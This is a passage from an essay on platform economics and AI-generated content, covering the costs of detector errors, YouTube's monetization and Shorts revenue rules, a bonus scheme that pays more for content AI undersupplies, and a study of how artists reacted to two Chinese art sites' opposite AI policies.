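Chaimanowong cites a 2025 model by Jieteng Chen, Tony Ke and Jiwoong Shin in which the most accurate detector is not always the best one for the platform. Their model concerns what consumers infer from detection and how creators respond to it. A simpler reason the most accurate detector may not be best is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some mistakes do more harm than others.

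Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 uploads are AI-generated. A strict detector wrongly flags 4% of human-made videos and misses 1% of generated ones, for a total of 370 mistakes. A lenient detector wrongly flags 1% of human-made videos but misses half the generated ones, for a total of 590. If each wrong flag drives away a human creator, and losing a creator harms the platform ten times as much as missing a generated video, the strict detector's mistakes do 3,610 units of harm and the lenient one's do 1,400.

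Producers also adapt to detectors, so a detector that is accurate in tests may become less accurate once a platform penalizes the content it flags. Chaimanowong notes that existing methods often perform poorly on output from unfamiliar generators, and ordinary editing can remove some of the records that AI companies attach to their models' output. Indicator's guide to AI labels also calls detection technically challenging, especially when users try to evade it. A penalty also gives honest producers a reason to stop disclosing their use of AI.

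### Withholding payment

YouTube relies more on payment rules than on bans. In July 2025 it announced tighter enforcement against "mass-produced or repetitive" videos, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube doesn’t want to monetize “mass-produced or repetitive” content* (2025). A year later it listed three kinds of video that can't earn money through its partner programme, according to Tubefilter (2026):

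- generic or repetitive content, such as videos in which characters keep meeting the same situation with the same outcome
- unsatisfying or off-putting content
- AI personas that discuss sensitive topics, such as health or finance.

Only the rule on personas depends on the use of AI. The rule on off-putting content covers material such as videos built around animals in distress, whether or not AI made them, as TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* explains.

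YouTube judges repetition partly by how a viewer would feel after several videos from the same channel. This is a sensible way to find producers who copy their own successes, but it works less well against an operation like Doublespeed, which can put each version of a video on a different account.

A further change will make splitting a business across channels less profitable. From 1 February 2027, YouTube will share revenue from Shorts only with channels that have had at least 10 million qualified Shorts views in the previous 90 days. Fifty channels with a million views each would get nothing. The rule would also exclude a human creator with one much-loved video and 9 million views, while a channel with 1,000 dull videos and 10,000 views on each would qualify. YouTube says the change is unlikely to affect creators who already earn significant revenue from Shorts.

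#### Who can afford the mistakes

Cheap videos can stay profitable even if a platform refuses to pay for any video its detector flags and the detector flags a large share of them. In the earlier example, a human-made video costs $200 and earns $240 on average, while a generated one costs $1 and earns $12.

| Detector | Expected profit, human-made video | Expected profit, generated video |
|---|---|---|
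| None | $40 | $11 |
| Right 95% of the time | $28 | −$0.40 |
| Same error rates as GPT-5.4-mini on images | $15 | $3 |

The 95% detector makes generated videos unprofitable, but it also cuts the human creator's profit by 30%. The worse detector cuts that profit by more than 60%, and generated videos are still worth making. The platform has to withhold payment from about 92% of generated videos to stop the generative producer, but the human creator gives up if the platform wrongly withholds payment from 17% of their videos.

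These figures assume that the platform checks every video in the same way. It could do better by checking only the few that earn a lot, since nearly all the income comes from hits. In the example, it would have to examine one in every 1,000 generated videos.

Payment rules don't remove a video from the feed, though, so viewers may still see it and it may still take attention from other creators. These rules also have little effect on anyone who uses free videos to sell food supplements.

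### A bonus for what AI undersupplies

Chaimanowong proposes paying more for some content instead of less for AI content. The scheme applies to the model in which AI pictures are free but fall in random niches, such as too many Shiba Inus and too few greyhounds. The platform chooses a threshold v and a bonus w, then adds

w if a picture's ordinary income is at least v, and nothing otherwise

The platform pays the bonus without checking whether a person or an AI made the picture. Greyhound pictures earn more than Shiba pictures because they are scarce, so only they reach the threshold for the bonus. AI greyhounds qualify too, but AI produces a greyhound only one time in five. A bonus of 0.25 therefore adds 0.25 per picture for an artist who draws greyhounds by hand, but only 0.05 on average for someone using AI.

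As more artists draw greyhounds, each picture earns less, until its ordinary income falls to the threshold. A lower threshold therefore brings in more greyhounds, but the platform has to pay a larger bonus. The table applies the paper's formulas to the dog example, with handmade work costing 0.4. Costs, thresholds and bonuses are again multiples of the base amount. The profit columns assume that the platform and creators share total revenue of 100.

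| Threshold | Bonus | Creators who work by hand | Greyhound share of pictures | Profit if platform keeps 90% of revenue | Profit if platform keeps 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 10% | 28% | 87.7 | 43.8 |
| 1.15 | 0.25 | 22% | 38% | 88.4 | 39.4 |
| 1.05 | 0.40 | 31% | 45% | 88.1 | 35.1 |

The scheme can bring supply as close to demand as the platform likes, but it can't make them match exactly. At an exact match, either every picture or none would get the bonus, so artists would go back to AI, as they would without the scheme. Even very close to an exact match, about 62% of creators in this example would still use AI.

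Chaimanowong also simulated the scheme with a poorly trained image generator. Without a bonus, the platform's revenue was 87% of its maximum. The more profitable of two versions of the scheme raised revenue to 96%, but the platform spent about 70% of the gain on bonuses, so profit rose by only 3%. A lower threshold raised revenue to 97% but profit by only 1%.

The benefit was larger in the ten-period simulation, where generators learned from the platform's own content. The best scheme tested raised total profit by nearly 8%, because the extra handmade work kept generators from drifting towards content that few people wanted. The most generous scheme matched demand most closely but raised total profit by only 2%.

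The main weakness is that these simulations assume the platform keeps 90% of revenue, while Chaimanowong gives 30% to 45% as typical of major platforms such as Meta and YouTube. In the dog example with a cost of 0.4, a bonus raises profit only if the platform keeps more than about 77%. The proof that no other payment scheme could earn the platform more doesn't cover the simulations, because in the settings used here it applies only if the platform keeps at most two-thirds of revenue.

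A good generator can also make the scheme pointless. In another of Chaimanowong's examples, working by hand costs the full base amount and the platform keeps 85% of revenue. Bonuses are worth paying if 10% or 15% of AI output goes to the neglected half of the audience, but at 20% the platform does best to pay no bonuses and let everyone use AI.

On a real video feed, the scheme would probably also reward hits instead of work in neglected niches. In the model, all the pictures in a niche earn the same, so high income is a sign that the niche is neglected. Success on TikTok is so uneven that income mostly depends on whether a video was a hit. The bonus would then encourage producers to post many variants in the hope that one becomes a hit, even in crowded niches. A platform could base the bonus on the average income in a niche, but it would first have to define the boundaries between niches.

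### How artists respond to a platform's stance

Policies on AI also affect how much human artists post. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) studies two Chinese art sites that made opposite decisions about AI. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art on 22 February 2023. LOFTER launched a tool on 6 March that made profile pictures from written prompts. Artists protested, and LOFTER said two days later that it had taken the tool offline.

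The researchers compared artists who had spent the same amount of time on a site. For example, they compared artists who had been on LOFTER for a year when the tool launched with artists who had reached one year several months earlier, before the tool existed.

*Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), the Marketing Science Institute's summary of a talk by Fu, reports that activity on LOFTER fell by more than 15% and stayed lower for at least six months. On Graffiti Kingdom, activity rose for about two months, even though the site had lost its AI-generated uploads, and then returned to normal.

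The size of these effects depends on the method. The 15% figure fits a logarithmic measure that gives relatively little weight to prolific artists. When the researchers modelled the number of works directly, uploads to LOFTER fell by about 23% in the first month and roughly 45% in the next two, which is closer to the 40% to 50% in Lin's earlier summary of the study. For Graffiti Kingdom, a six-month analysis found a gain of 2% to 3% in every month, rather than a gain that faded after two months. Either way, the gain from the ban was much smaller than the loss from the tool.

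Only 7% of artists' complaints were about how the tool worked. The rest reflected wider worries about replacement, poor quality and copyright. Popular artists and those who also posted on other sites cut back most. Fu and Ghose say in *When Adding is Subtracting*, NYU Stern's summary of the research, that such decisions signal to people how much their skills will be valued.

Some LOFTER artists may have moved to Graffiti Kingdom, which would count as a loss on one site and a gain on the other. The study therefore can't show how much less art people made overall, and Lin found that DeviantArt's artists kept posting on Instagram. But losing artists to a rival still harms a platform that depends on human artists.

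### Platforms that also supply the tools

Several platforms that restrict AI content also encourage people to make it. YouTube reported in its chief executive's letter for 2026 that more than a million channels a day had used its AI creation tools in December, and promised a feature that lets creators make Shorts with their own likeness. Snap's exemption covers its own tools, and TikTok offers sellers its AI Video Maker. Indicator points out that Google and Meta both develop generators and run platforms.

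A platform can, without hypocrisy, want people to use AI for a better background but not to post a thousand copies of the same monkey video. But a company that sells or promotes a generator has a reason to define unacceptable content narrowly enough that the rules don't affect its own customers.

A platform that supplies the generator can label content more easily because it knows when someone has used it. YouTube labels content from its own AI products and requires creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content that they make with other tools. If labels began to reduce a video's reach, producers would have a reason to switch to outside tools and not disclose that they had used AI.

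A platform could also charge for its generator. Chaimanowong cites a model by Di Yuan and colleagues in which free AI attracts so many low-quality creators that high-quality ones leave, and a fee prevents this. Like a charge for trial audiences, a fee would cost the most for producers who make many attempts, but here too they could switch to somebody else's tool.

YouTube's survey about slop involves a further conflict of interest. Constantin reports concerns that Google may use the answers to train its own video models, which could make their videos better, or just harder for viewers to recognise as AI.

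### Judging origin or judging quality

Supporters of origin rules can argue that it matters who made something, even if AI could have made it equally well. An article on the OECD's AI site says that people often need to know whether content came from a person, because making content is a social practice. Someone watching the knife restoration may care that a woman actually removed the rust. Even a well-written knife review is worth very little if it comes from software, which has never used a knife.

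An origin rule also means the platform doesn't have to judge quality. A photographer can understand and follow a rule like "no AI-generated pictures", but nobody knows in advance whether YouTube will find a video "unsatisfying". If the platform measures quality by engagement, a quality rule still rewards content tuned for engagement.

The case against origin rules is that they exclude a careful animator who uses AI throughout but allow a person who films fake animal rescues. They also rely on detectors, which make the mistakes described above, and on a distinction between assistance and generation that gets harder to draw as more software includes AI.

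Tianxin Zou and colleagues make an economic case for clear labels, a milder measure than a ban. In their model, described by the University of Florida (2026), AI content of middling quality hurts both consumers and professional creators because it makes good work harder to find. Labels would let people choose what to watch before they give up on the platform. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, also want platforms to give users tools and education, alongside more direct and comprehensive rules. But labels help only when they are accurate, and more than half of the AI posts in Stanusch and colleagues' TikTok sample had no disclosure.

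Rules against repetition and bulk uploading are based on a producer's behaviour over time, which is better evidence of tuning than the origin or quality of one video. They can apply to both people and AI, and they don't penalise the animator. To enforce them against a producer with fifty accounts, a platform has to link the accounts using evidence such as shared devices and payment details, which viewers and AI detectors can't get from a video.
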